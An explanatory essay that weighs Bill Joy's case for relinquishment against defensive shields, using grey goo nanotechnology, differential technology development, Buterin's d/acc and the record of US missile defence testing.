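# Can defences against dangerous technologies arrive in time without adding risk?

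## The two objections to relying on defences

People can respond to a technology that can do great harm by building defences against it or by holding back the technology itself. Defences include vaccines against infectious diseases, interceptors against missiles, and software patches against break-ins. The choice between the two responses comes up over nuclear weapons, encryption, laboratory work on dangerous germs and advanced artificial intelligence, and it depends largely on how far people can rely on defences.

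Relying on defences raises two questions. Will protection be in wide use before the dangerous technology is? And even if it arrives in time, will it remove more risk than it creates? The computer scientist Bill Joy answered no to both in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that shields against the most powerful new technologies could not be ready "in the time frame of interest", and that the side effects of developing them would be "at least as dangerous" as the technologies themselves. He preferred relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it.

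A recent version of the doubt concerns breadth as much as speed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of combining light regulation of AI with faster work on defensive technologies, because the defences would have to work in every domain where someone could build a weapon of mass destruction. The paper does allow that such work may avert some of the risks.

### The terms, with a house fire as the example

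A *shield* is a single protective system meant to stop a particular danger before it does harm, such as a ceiling sprinkler that protects against house fires. *Precaution* means acting against a possible harm before it occurs, either by restricting the source of the danger or by building a shield in advance. A landlord who forbids candles does the first, and one who allows candles but installs sprinklers does the second. People who favour precaution can therefore still disagree widely about what to do.

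*Resilience* is the capacity to absorb harm, recover and learn, including from dangers nobody predicted. Savings and a relative with a spare room, for example, help a family as much after a burst pipe as after a fire. Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, thought resilience was usually a better strategy than trying to prevent every harm. But people can disagree about what resilience should involve. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points to a tension between coping, which preserves what was there before, and adapting, which may mean changing it. After a fire, a family could cope by rebuilding the same wooden house or adapt by building a brick one.

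An *adaptive response* is a measure that people adjust as they learn more about the danger, as when a town bans bonfires in a dry August and lifts the ban after rain. A *portfolio* is a set of different protective measures held at once so that no single failure decides the outcome, such as a household's alarm, extinguisher, second exit and insurance policy. Something is *dual-use* if it can be used for both benefit and harm, as petrol can be used to run a car or commit arson.

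The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm. A match costs almost nothing and fireproofing a house costs a great deal, so on materials alone arson favours the attacker. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* expresses the balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, and uses two invented countries to show how easily it changes. Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, and the attack would cost three times as much as the defence, a ratio of 3:1, which favours defence. If Countryland wants all of it, Nationplace has to spread a small population thinly, and the ratio falls to 1:1. If Nationplace is the attacker instead, the ratio is 1:6, because Countryland lies open and would pay six times as much to defend itself as Nationplace would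 to attack. Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives 1:2, and the essay concludes that both countries then have reason to strike first, even though one of them holds a strong defensive position. Calling a technology "defensive" therefore leaves out who is attacking whom, and for what.

"Precaution" is the most confusing of these terms because it covers both restricting a technology and building defences against it, and Joy's objections apply only to building defences. Someone who finds them convincing can still restrict the technology, as Joy recommended. Usage is no clearer elsewhere. Lodge (2009), writing on the public management of risk, counts decisions about how much defence to build as "anticipation".

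Attempts to restrict technologies also have a record of failure. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or limit technologies, from margarine in Canada to blinding laser weapons. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible installations, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he describes worked completely. This record is the main reason to take shields seriously despite Joy's argument.

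### When a defence has arrived

A defence passes through five steps before it protects a population. Someone has to recognise the danger, researchers have to find something that works and then test it, manufacturers have to produce enough of it, and people have to adopt it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which considers whether engineered disease could end technological societies, gives a more detailed list. Unless people can be vaccinated before the attack, defenders must detect the attack, characterise the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes root. The paper also adds a step outside engineering, the decision to activate the defence, which somebody has to make correctly and in time.

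The *exposure gap* is the time between a dangerous technology becoming usable and a defence against it being widely used. Inventing the defence is not enough to end the gap, because a defence protects only the people who use it.

The American seat belt shows how long the last step can take. According to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), systematic efforts at road safety began only in the 1960s, although in 1925 Americans were dying on the roads at ten times the 1997 rate per mile travelled. In 1966, after five years of rising death rates, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards, and manufacturers built belts into cars. In 1981 about 11% of people wore them. Use began to climb after the first state passed a belt-use law in 1984, and it reached 68% in 1997. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts use among adults in front seats at 91.3%.

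NHTSA, the US road safety agency, also reports that wearing a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of fatal injury to people in the front seats of cars by 45%. As a rough calculation, if belts were equally effective throughout and wearers and non-wearers crashed equally often, belts prevented about 5% of the front-seat deaths that would otherwise have happened in 1981 (0.45 × 0.11) and about 41% in 2025 (0.45 × 0.913). On those assumptions, the entire difference comes from more people wearing belts. CDC credits legislation, visible policing and public education for the rise in belt use up to 1997, and reports that use rose by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3 in states that let police stop a car solely because someone wasn't wearing a belt.

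Armed forces can be as slow as motorists to adopt safety measures. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks and took years to implement them despite a mandate, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that poor incentives can leave available defences unused, and that delays grow when each attack needs its own defence. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, concludes that defenders should plan the uptake of a technology in advance and carry out the plan once the technology exists.

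All this favours Joy, but attackers have steps to go through as well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) stresses that turning a scientific discovery into a working capability takes long trial and error. At its peak the atomic bomb project took about one in a thousand American workers and one five-hundredth of national output, and in biotechnology even large specialised teams struggle to make products that work reliably. A well-funded, well-coordinated group of defenders might therefore turn a new discovery into protection before a small group turns it into a weapon. This argument is good for dangers that need big teams, but much weaker for what Sandberg calls "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop cheaply and unobserved. It also gives little comfort if there are very many possible attacks. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*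 considers a million attacks, each needing a year's work on a tailored defence, which would leave a gap of a million years if the defences were developed one after another.

People can also shorten the gap by delaying the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to let a risky technology spread, assumes that harms are harder to mitigate once the technology operates at large scale. A slower rollout then gives defenders more time and keeps their problem smaller while they work on it, so restriction and defence can support each other. Adaptive limits do best in the model.

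Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn this into a principle of changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Besides shields, Sandberg includes safety technologies that modify the dangerous thing itself, such as a lock on a warhead, and substitutes that deliver the same benefit with less danger, such as solar power in place of fossil fuels. His historical example of a bad order is that vaccines came after long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why they had to, and if they had come first, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics.

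A long gap does not prove that disaster will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI systems, τ_AI, with the time needed to assess and respond to each change, τ_response. If τ_AI < τ_response, changes arrive faster than people can respond to them. But existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may delay deployment until better controls are ready. The gap measures how long people are exposed. How much harm results also depends on the size of each change, the margin of safety and what else protects people in the meantime.

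### How a defence adds danger

*Added risk* is the danger that comes from developing, testing, owning or relying on a defence. It has at least five routes.

Accidents can happen during the research, before any defence exists. For example, testing a vaccine against a live germ requires keeping a supply of the germ, which could escape. The research also produces knowledge that attackers can use, and it is hard to predict what knowledge will be used for. Sandberg recalls the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret. American engineers translated his book, and it contributed to the design of the US stealth bomber. If Cold War censors could miss the military use of his work, defensive researchers will sometimes publish things they should have kept secret.

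A defence that is harmless in itself can also raise the total risk through how rivals respond. An invented example in the essay by The Course Correct shows how. Nationplace stockpiles defensive equipment against Countryland, and a third country, the exposed Stateground, panics and arms for attack. Later, Countryland builds impenetrable walls. Stateground has secretly held biological weapons for years but never used them, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so in protecting itself from one neighbour, Countryland has made the other's weapons usable. The essay concedes that an alliance, or walls that people still cross in large numbers, might avoid this result.

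The defence itself may fail. A sprinkler that goes off without a fire ruins the room. If a sprinkler doesn't go off during a fire, tenants who threw out their extinguisher when it was installed are worse off than before. Adding more equipment may not solve the problem, because each device can also fail. Wildavsky devoted a chapter to whether adding safety devices makes nuclear power plants safer.

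The other objection is false confidence, or risk compensation, where people who feel protected take more risks. A driver who trusts a seat belt may drive faster. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, suggests that countries with better bunkers might likewise start more wars. As a remedy, it proposes international clauses under which an aggressor's bunkers would destroy themselves, but it is hard to imagine any government signing them.

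These risks start and end at different times. The risk of a laboratory accident ends when the laboratory closes, but published knowledge remains available. Malfunction and false confidence become serious risks only once the defence is in use, while rivals may react as soon as they hear of the project. Any estimate of added risk therefore has to cover both the years of research and the years of use.

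### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a danger carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Work on a shield takes ten years and adds 0.3 percentage points a year while it lasts, so the yearly risk during research is 1.3%, and over the decade the project costs 10 × 0.3 = 3 points of extra risk. The finished shield cuts the original danger to 0.2% a year. It also goes on adding 0.3, because people still have to store it, run it and rely on it. The total is 0.5%, against 1% with no shield, a saving of 0.5 points a year. Paying back the research takes 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years, so the shield breaks even six years after it arrives, or sixteen years after the work began. (This ignores compounding. Including it moves the date by about nine days.)

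If a defence arrives later, the research adds more risk and fewer years remain to offset it. At these rates, the break-even point always falls at 1.6 times the length of the research, counted from the start of the research. Suppose also that the danger lasts only thirty years, perhaps because a safer technology then replaces the dangerous one.

| Years of research | Extra risk during research | Break-even, from the start | Net result over 30 years |
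|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | year 16 | 7 points less risk |
| 15 | 4.5 points | year 24 | 3 points less risk |
| 20 | 6 points | year 32 | 1 point more risk |

A shield that is a good investment if it takes ten years to build is a bad one if it takes twenty, even if it works equally well once finished. The break-even build time is 18 years and nine months.

The effect of a delay in adoption depends on whether the added risk continues during the delay. Suppose the research still takes ten years, but the shield takes another ten to come into wide use. If the added risk stops when the research ends, the total added risk stays at 3 points, the break-even point moves to year 26, and there is still a net gain of 2 points after thirty years. If the added risk continues until the shield is in wide use, for example because attackers already have the knowledge, the result is the one in the bottom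 row of the table.

A shield can also arrive on time and still increase the total risk. Suppose the danger becomes usable only in year ten, on the day the shield enters wide use. The exposure gap is zero, so Joy's objection about timing fails, but the research has still added 3 points of risk. Whether the shield ever offsets them depends on how much risk it adds once finished. It does so in six years if it adds 0.3 points a year, but never if it adds 0.8, because it then adds as much risk as it removes. Joy's claim that the side effects are at least as dangerous as the original threat amounts here to an added risk of at least 1 point a year. The yearly total with the finished shield would then be at least 1.2%, which is worse than having no shield, whenever it arrived.

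## The proposed shield against self-replicating machines

Joy was objecting to a proposed shield against self-replicating machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described a future nanotechnology in which tiny machines, which he called assemblers, would build products by putting molecules in place one at a time. Assemblers could make almost anything cheaply, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that some self-copying machines, or replicators, might feed on living things. Artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones, and artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. This was later called the "gray goo" problem. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle trace fears of runaway machines back to the 1910s, but they credit Drexler with the first discussion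 of safeguards for replicators of molecular size.

One of his safeguards was an "active shield", which Joy describes as a form of immune system for the biosphere. It would consist of machines that search for dangerous replicators and attack them, whether the replicators had escaped from a laboratory or been released on purpose. The shield would have to recognise replicators of all kinds, including designs nobody had seen before, and operate wherever there was life to protect.

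Drexler thought that replicators could easily be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". Preparation matters because replicators would multiply exponentially. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, treats 100 seconds as a plausible minimum doubling time for a very simple machine. At that rate, replicators that had consumed about a thousandth of the living world would need only ten more doublings, or about 17 minutes, to consume the rest. Real replicators would run into limits long before consuming everything, but it would still be too late to start designing a shield after the first visible damage.

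For years the idea had little engineering behind it. In August 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether anybody knew of work on whether active shields were feasible. Anders Sandberg answered, in a message Bostrom quoted the next day, that immune systems work fairly well against natural "goo" but use a lot of energy. Sandberg concluded that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

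### Joy's premises

Joy reread Drexler's book in 1999 and found some of its safeguards naive. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could destroy humanity, because their products can copy themselves and because small groups could use them with knowledge alone.
2. Nobody can build shields against these technologies in time.
3. Developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies, so a punctual shield would not help either.
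4. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the same dangers might follow those who left.
5. The only realistic course left is relinquishment.

Joy argues for the first premise at length. He points out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas a replicator can make many copies of itself. Nuclear weapons also required scarce materials and closely guarded information, which governments could control.

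Joy mostly asserts the second premise. His evidence is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield project of the 1980s. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke against the project, but even Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so. For robotics and genetic engineering, Joy says only that similar difficulties apply.

The third premise rests on Drexler's shield and a prediction by Clarke. The shield might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, as in an autoimmune disease. Joy writes that nothing could prevent this, without explaining why no design could. Clarke predicted that research on a total missile defence would produce far worse weapons as a by-product. Even if Joy and Clarke are right, this shows only that some shields would be as dangerous as the threat, and Joy's argument requires that all of them would be.

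His conclusion also depends on relinquishment working. As precedents, he cites the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons. He acknowledges that the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, so inspectors would have to check ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. But he never asks whether relinquishment could be in place in time, as he does for shields. His precedents are also weaker than he suggests. Sandberg considers enforcement of the chemical weapons ban fairly effective, though states have still acquired and used such weapons. The biological weapons ban has no enforcement, and Sandberg attributes its success so far to a strong taboo and general political agreement.

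Joy also expected assemblers too early. He thought the breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. A review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found no consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. Defenders have therefore had more time than Joy expected, but nobody has used it to build an active shield.

### Computer viruses and the social brakes on technology

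Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied by pointing to computer viruses, which also copy themselves but which defenders have largely kept in check without anyone giving up computers. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) explain that this is possible because the connections that carry a virus around the world also carry the remedy and help investigators trace the source. As a last resort, users can disconnect their machines.

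Joy had already answered part of this in his essay. A computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network, but a physical replicator could do irreversible damage, because the biosphere can't be restored from a backup as a computer can. Defenders also learn a great deal about viruses from computers that have already been infected, which is acceptable only when early losses are small.

The record also depends partly on the restraint of people who write viruses. Freitas and Merkle cite the journalist Clive Thompson, who found that some skilled virus writers sent each new virus to antivirus companies before anyone could release it. Thompson also met an Austrian programmer who had put a free virus generator online that let users choose the damage from a menu. Kurzweil's example shows resilience against many small attacks, but it is much weaker evidence for a shield that must work the first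 time.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked with the research laboratory Xerox PARC, objected more broadly. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accuse Joy of tunnel vision because he follows the technology and leaves out the governments, courts, protesters and customers who change its course. They compare his forecast with those for nuclear power. According to their 2001 chapter, experts as late as 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but about 100 were running when the chapter was written. Genetically modified food also looked unstoppable until European regulators, Indian protesters and worried shoppers intervened.

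They also question how independent a replicator could be. Living things spread out of control when they find a suitable niche without predators, as an Australasian seaweed did off the coasts of France and California. An early artificial replicator would depend on carefully controlled laboratory conditions, so people could contain it by changing them.

This is a good reply to the idea that technology follows a fixed course, but it is weaker when applied to the people Joy feared most. Shoppers can refuse a product and protesters can delay a power station, but neither can influence a small group working in secret. Arguments based on how difficult something is today can also become outdated. In 2000, Brown and Duguid thought computer science was about as far as ever from producing a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

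Their most interesting point is that a warning can help prevent the danger it describes. They thought Joy's essay might be one such warning, and it did have some effect. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety issues were settled.

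### Waste heat as a warning

Robert Freitas made the first quantitative test of Joy's fears by calculating how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. The main limit in his analysis is heat, because replicators that work quickly would warm the planet. He assumes that breaking and remaking chemical bonds to build a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood.

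By Freitas's equation, an Earth four degrees warmer radiates about 6% more heat. Replicators that keep the warming to four degrees can therefore release heat at only about 6% of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground, and would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators produce more heat and can be detected sooner. In one of his examples, machines that could copy themselves in 100 seconds let the Earth warm by about 19 degrees. They reach that heat limit after converting just 0.001% of the world's biomass, and the last 17 doublings then take seven months instead of half an hour. Slow replicators must also outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimates would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of all biomass each year.

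The reassuring figure of 20 months depends heavily on assuming that the process releases 100 megajoules. Drexler believed that a very efficient process might release as little as 0.1 megajoules. In that case, according to Freitas's table, the final doubling could finish in about 14 hours with the same four degrees of warming. Freitas replies that nobody knows of a design that efficient, and that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient. His reply is plausible for early machines but harder to rely on if the shield has to last.

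Freitas's hardest case for defenders is "gray dust", replicators that float in the air, run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. A single machine could in theory multiply enough to block out the sun in two days. If instruments detect the dust when it covers 1% of the sky, defenders have about three and a half hours before it covers the whole sky. Freitas thinks better dust monitors might detect a population a hundred million times smaller than the final one. By his growth formula, that would extend the warning to only about 14 hours.

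He then sketches a specific defence. One million sites, about one for every town, would each launch 88 kilograms of tiny flying robots. The robots would spread a net over the whole Earth, fine enough to catch the dust, and let the net sink through the atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours, and several might be necessary, so the sky would go dark before the first sweep ended. This need not be fatal, since the dust blocks its own sunlight and stops multiplying exponentially once the sky is full. The dust would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon, which gives the robots time to catch up.

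These calculations help defenders less than they seem to, because detection gives people time to deploy a shield they already have but, in the dust case, no time to invent one. On the exposure gap, Freitas therefore agrees with Drexler that the shield must come first, but he does not resolve Joy's doubt about whether it could.

Freitas responds more fully to the charge that the shield would add risk. His robots cannot copy themselves, so a faulty one cannot multiply, which rules out the worst kind of autoimmune attack, though ordinary mistakes remain possible. The net would also encounter spores, bacteria, at least a billion billion insects and some 300 billion birds, and Freitas accepts that the operators would need procedures for inspecting or quarantining the animals. A defence against deliberate attack would be even more intrusive. An attacker could let replicators multiply undetected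 inside people's bodies, then make them all turn destructive at once. To find them in time, Freitas considers putting about 100 billion monitoring robots into each person, enough to check every cell daily.

Freitas and Merkle report that in late 2000 Joy called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. A writer in Nanotechnology Now (2004) also described Drexler's active shields as "seemingly suicidal", but admitted that he had struggled to think of a viable alternative.

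### Factories instead of free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler himself had moved away from the view of manufacturing that made the shield seem necessary. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, he argued that useful manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory, a fixed machine with molecular tools inside it, could be very productive without being able to move about, feed on natural materials or mutate.

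The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, says gray goo would have to combine five things in one tiny package: a means of movement, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a way of digesting random chemicals, and the tools to build copies. The working parts of a nanofactory have only the last of these, and they stop if someone unplugs them. Nobody would therefore produce goo by accident while trying to make something useful.

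This is the best reply to Joy, because it removes the danger of an accident and so makes a shield against one unnecessary. It does not deal with malice, however. Freitas and Merkle concede that somebody may build an inefficient and unnecessary machine anyway, for instance as a tool for blackmail. Phoenix and Drexler thought the greater danger lay in ordinary weapons, which would be easier than goo to build with nanotechnology and would attract more money. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message, similarly argues that armies would have better jet fighters and nuclear weapons in huge numbers long before replicators fought each other. Neither Drexler's original shield nor Freitas's nets would stop these weapons.

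The critics recommended limited relinquishment to prevent deliberate goo. Freitas had proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators, while allowing computer simulations. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on building anything that resembles a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Such a ban is more likely to work than most because few people would want goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology sees almost no military or commercial value in it. The ban also allows the valuable uses of nanotechnology, so researchers have less reason to evade it.

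Joy also shifted his position. Freitas and Merkle report that in late 2003 he said these technologies would not stop themselves and that people should do whatever they could to give "the good guys a head start". By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how much to ban and how far to trust a shield.

### Changing the order of arrival

Differential technology development means giving one group of technologies a head start. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as more achievable than halting technology altogether.

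The case for the shield begins with doubts about relinquishment. Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to block nanotechnology would fail and would mainly slow down responsible researchers, including those working on defences. They support this with a story from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and later German missiles fell on London instead of British ones on Germany. The story is too simple, because some seventy years separate the law from the missiles, and many other factors affected which country developed rockets.

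Sandberg gives a more careful reason when he discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. If that is even roughly true, most bans only delay technologies. People can still influence which technologies arrive first, and many develop slowly and independently enough that their order is a matter of chance.

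Sandbrink and colleagues divide protective technologies into three kinds, and shields are only one of them. The last column of the table classifies the proposals above under this scheme.

| Kind | How it reduces the danger | Familiar example | Example from nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the dangerous technology | Carbon capture at a power station | Replicators that stop without instructions from outside |
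| Defensive | Protects against it without modifying it | Quarantine against an infectious disease | Drexler's active shield |
| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less danger | Solar power in place of coal | A nanofactory in place of free-living assemblers |

Joy considered only defensive technologies. His objections are much weaker against substitutes, which do not have to seek out anything, and safety features, which do not have to outpace an attacker.

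The 2022 version of the paper describes the approach as one lens among several, not a replacement for broader governance of innovation. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and keeps two requirements. People must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. The authors judge that both are sometimes possible.

Sandberg is more specific about when speeding up protective technology should work. The technology should act directly on the problem, since long chains of effects are hard to predict. Researchers should be able to speed it up, which is easier if they can improve something that already exists. It should spread easily and become cheaper as it does. It should also be possible to make the technology itself safe. Solar power meets these conditions well. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every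 doubling of the total number shipped. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings also show that governments can bring a technology forward, probably by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Drexler's shield does badly on almost all of these conditions. There is no working version to improve, it would need machines as advanced as the ones it fights, and Joy disputes that it would be safe. So a person can accept differential technology development in general and still reject Drexler's proposal, which started the argument.

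Sandberg also sees an advantage in having many groups that can each act alone, since a single funder who recognises a useful defence can pay for it while the rest hesitate. This is an advantage only if the defence really is useful, because harmful actions also become likely when just one group has to misjudge them. If Joy is right about a particular shield, one overconfident funder is enough to create the danger.

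### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has turned the principle into a political position he calls d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He argues that people should develop technology quickly and favour the kinds that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

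Buterin defends each part by describing what would happen without it. Without the preference for defence, a world where attack is easy is in constant danger of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then never leaves. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge can itself be the source of danger. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but does not expect it to work forever.

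Buterin's position conflicts with both Joy's essay and his 2003 remark. Freitas and Merkle also wanted responsible groups to advance while others fell behind, whereas Buterin wants defences that keep people safe without assuming that the good guys are in charge. Air filters in ordinary buildings would meet that standard, but a planetary net launched from a million sites would not, because someone has to control it.

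Decentralised defences are harder to fund. Many companies earn money by controlling something others need, and Buterin wants to avoid that kind of control, so he thinks open projects will often require public funding. He also concedes that critics who expect very powerful AI within a few years have a strong argument for slowing the danger directly.

### Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive

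All these proposals depend on someone being able to tell which technologies protect people, and people have misjudged this before. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said that his weapon would make war impossible, while the Soviet censors who passed Ufimtsev's work on radar failed to see its military value. Sandberg adds that people still disagree about whether encryption and the internet do more good than harm.

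A defence can also protect something harmful. Methods that stop users from tampering with an AI system protect a hospital's system and a dictator's surveillance system equally well. Engineers may correctly predict what a technology will do and still disagree about whether it should exist. In nanotechnology, a robot that can enter any human cell to look for intruders could itself be a harmful intruder.

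Sandberg answers that unreliable judgement can still be useful. It is fairly clear, for example, that solar power is good and a new long-lasting poison is bad. He expects prediction to be easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive than ordinary weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He also observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less often about what would make it safer.

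Sandbrink and colleagues avoid some of the problem by asking only which changes in timing would reduce a specific risk, given the other technologies around. Their approach requires deciding whether having nanofactories before free-living assemblers makes grey goo less likely, but not whether nanotechnology is defensive. Buterin treats the problem as one of design and proposes building tools that work better for protection than for destruction.

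These answers are convincing for seat belts and air filters, which are nearly useless as weapons, but much less so for machines that seek out and destroy their targets. An active shield contains both sorts of technology, and a government could build one part without the other. Thermometers on the sea floor, for example, could reveal replicators living there before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon, and thermometers cannot attack anyone. A government could install such instruments early and put off building the hunting robots, which carry most of the added risk. That might be enough against slow replicators, since 20 months leaves some time to act, but it would give only three and a half hours' notice of gray dust, and the government would have no robots ready to use against it.

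## Missile defence

The United States has been trying since 1957 to build a shield against long-range nuclear missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost at about $400 billion in 2020 prices and concludes that none of the systems has proved effective against a realistic attack. Joy cited only the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, but the rest of this history also supports his argument about timing, since the exposure gap has now lasted almost seventy years. Governments have meanwhile relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate so severely that nobody dares to attack first.

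### The treaty that limited shields

The first major agreement on missile defence restricted it in order to protect deterrence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible. They preferred to negotiate, so that Soviet leaders would have less reason to strike first or to build more missiles to overwhelm American defences. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The treaty was a form of relinquishment in which both countries gave up most of their defences but kept their missiles, which an interim agreement capped.

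President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was meant to replace the threat of retaliation with weapons, many of them in space, that would intercept Soviet missiles. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze set two conditions for any such defence. It had to be able to survive an attack, because an enemy would strike a vulnerable defence first. Stopping an additional warhead also had to cost less than adding one, because otherwise the enemy could always afford to build enough warheads to overcome the defence. The initiative never came close to meeting its goals.

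After the Cold War, American planners turned to smaller threats. A 1999 law called for a defence against a limited attack, which people understood to mean a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, or an accidental or unauthorised launch from Russia or China. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build such a defence.

### Three chances to stop a missile

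An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and defenders can try to stop it in three phases.

During the *boost phase*, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn brightly and the missile has not yet released its warheads, so a single hit destroys them all. But the American Physical Society calculates that an interceptor on land, at sea or in the air usually has to be launched within about 500 km of the interception point and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. North Korea's newer solid-fuel missile, the Hwasong-18, burns out so quickly that such interceptors could not protect the whole continental United States. Interceptors in orbit can pass closer to the launch site, but each spends most of its time over other parts of the world, so even in principle defenders would need at least 1,600 of them to stop one Hwasong-18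 and about 16,000 to stop ten launched together.

The *midcourse phase* lasts 20 to 30 minutes and takes place in space. Defenders have more time, perhaps enough for a second attempt, but a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. The attacker can release many balloons, hide the warhead, which is only about a metre long, inside one of them, or break the last rocket stage into fragments. All these objects look like points of light to the interceptor's own sensor until the last few seconds. The attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, creating a cloud of ionised gas hundreds of kilometres across, and many radars could not track anything behind it.

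In the *terminal phase*, which lasts less than a minute, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. The air strips away light decoys, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors have to be close to the target, so they can protect a city or a military base but not a country.

### What the tests showed

The only American system deployed to protect the mainland against intercontinental missiles works in the midcourse phase. It has 44 ground-based interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each costs about $70 million and carries a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

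The Bush administration wanted the system by 2004 and exempted it from the Pentagon's usual rule of "fly before you buy". Crews installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an interception test. This hurry to get a defence in place led to years of repairs, and the Missile Defense Agency made seven major attempts to fix the interceptors' kill vehicle in the fifteen years before the American Physical Society's study.

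Since 1999 the interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, and the conditions were much easier than in a real attack:

- Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile.
- In every successful test, the operators chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- When a test included decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference.
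- The agency has never tested the system against several missiles at once, and only once fired two interceptors at the same target.

The Pentagon has consistently rated its own missile defence tests as low in realism. The agency that runs them has good reason to avoid hard tests, because each test costs between $200 million and $300 million and is also used to show adversaries that their missiles would fail. By comparison, the US Navy tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before deployment and still tests it about five times a year.

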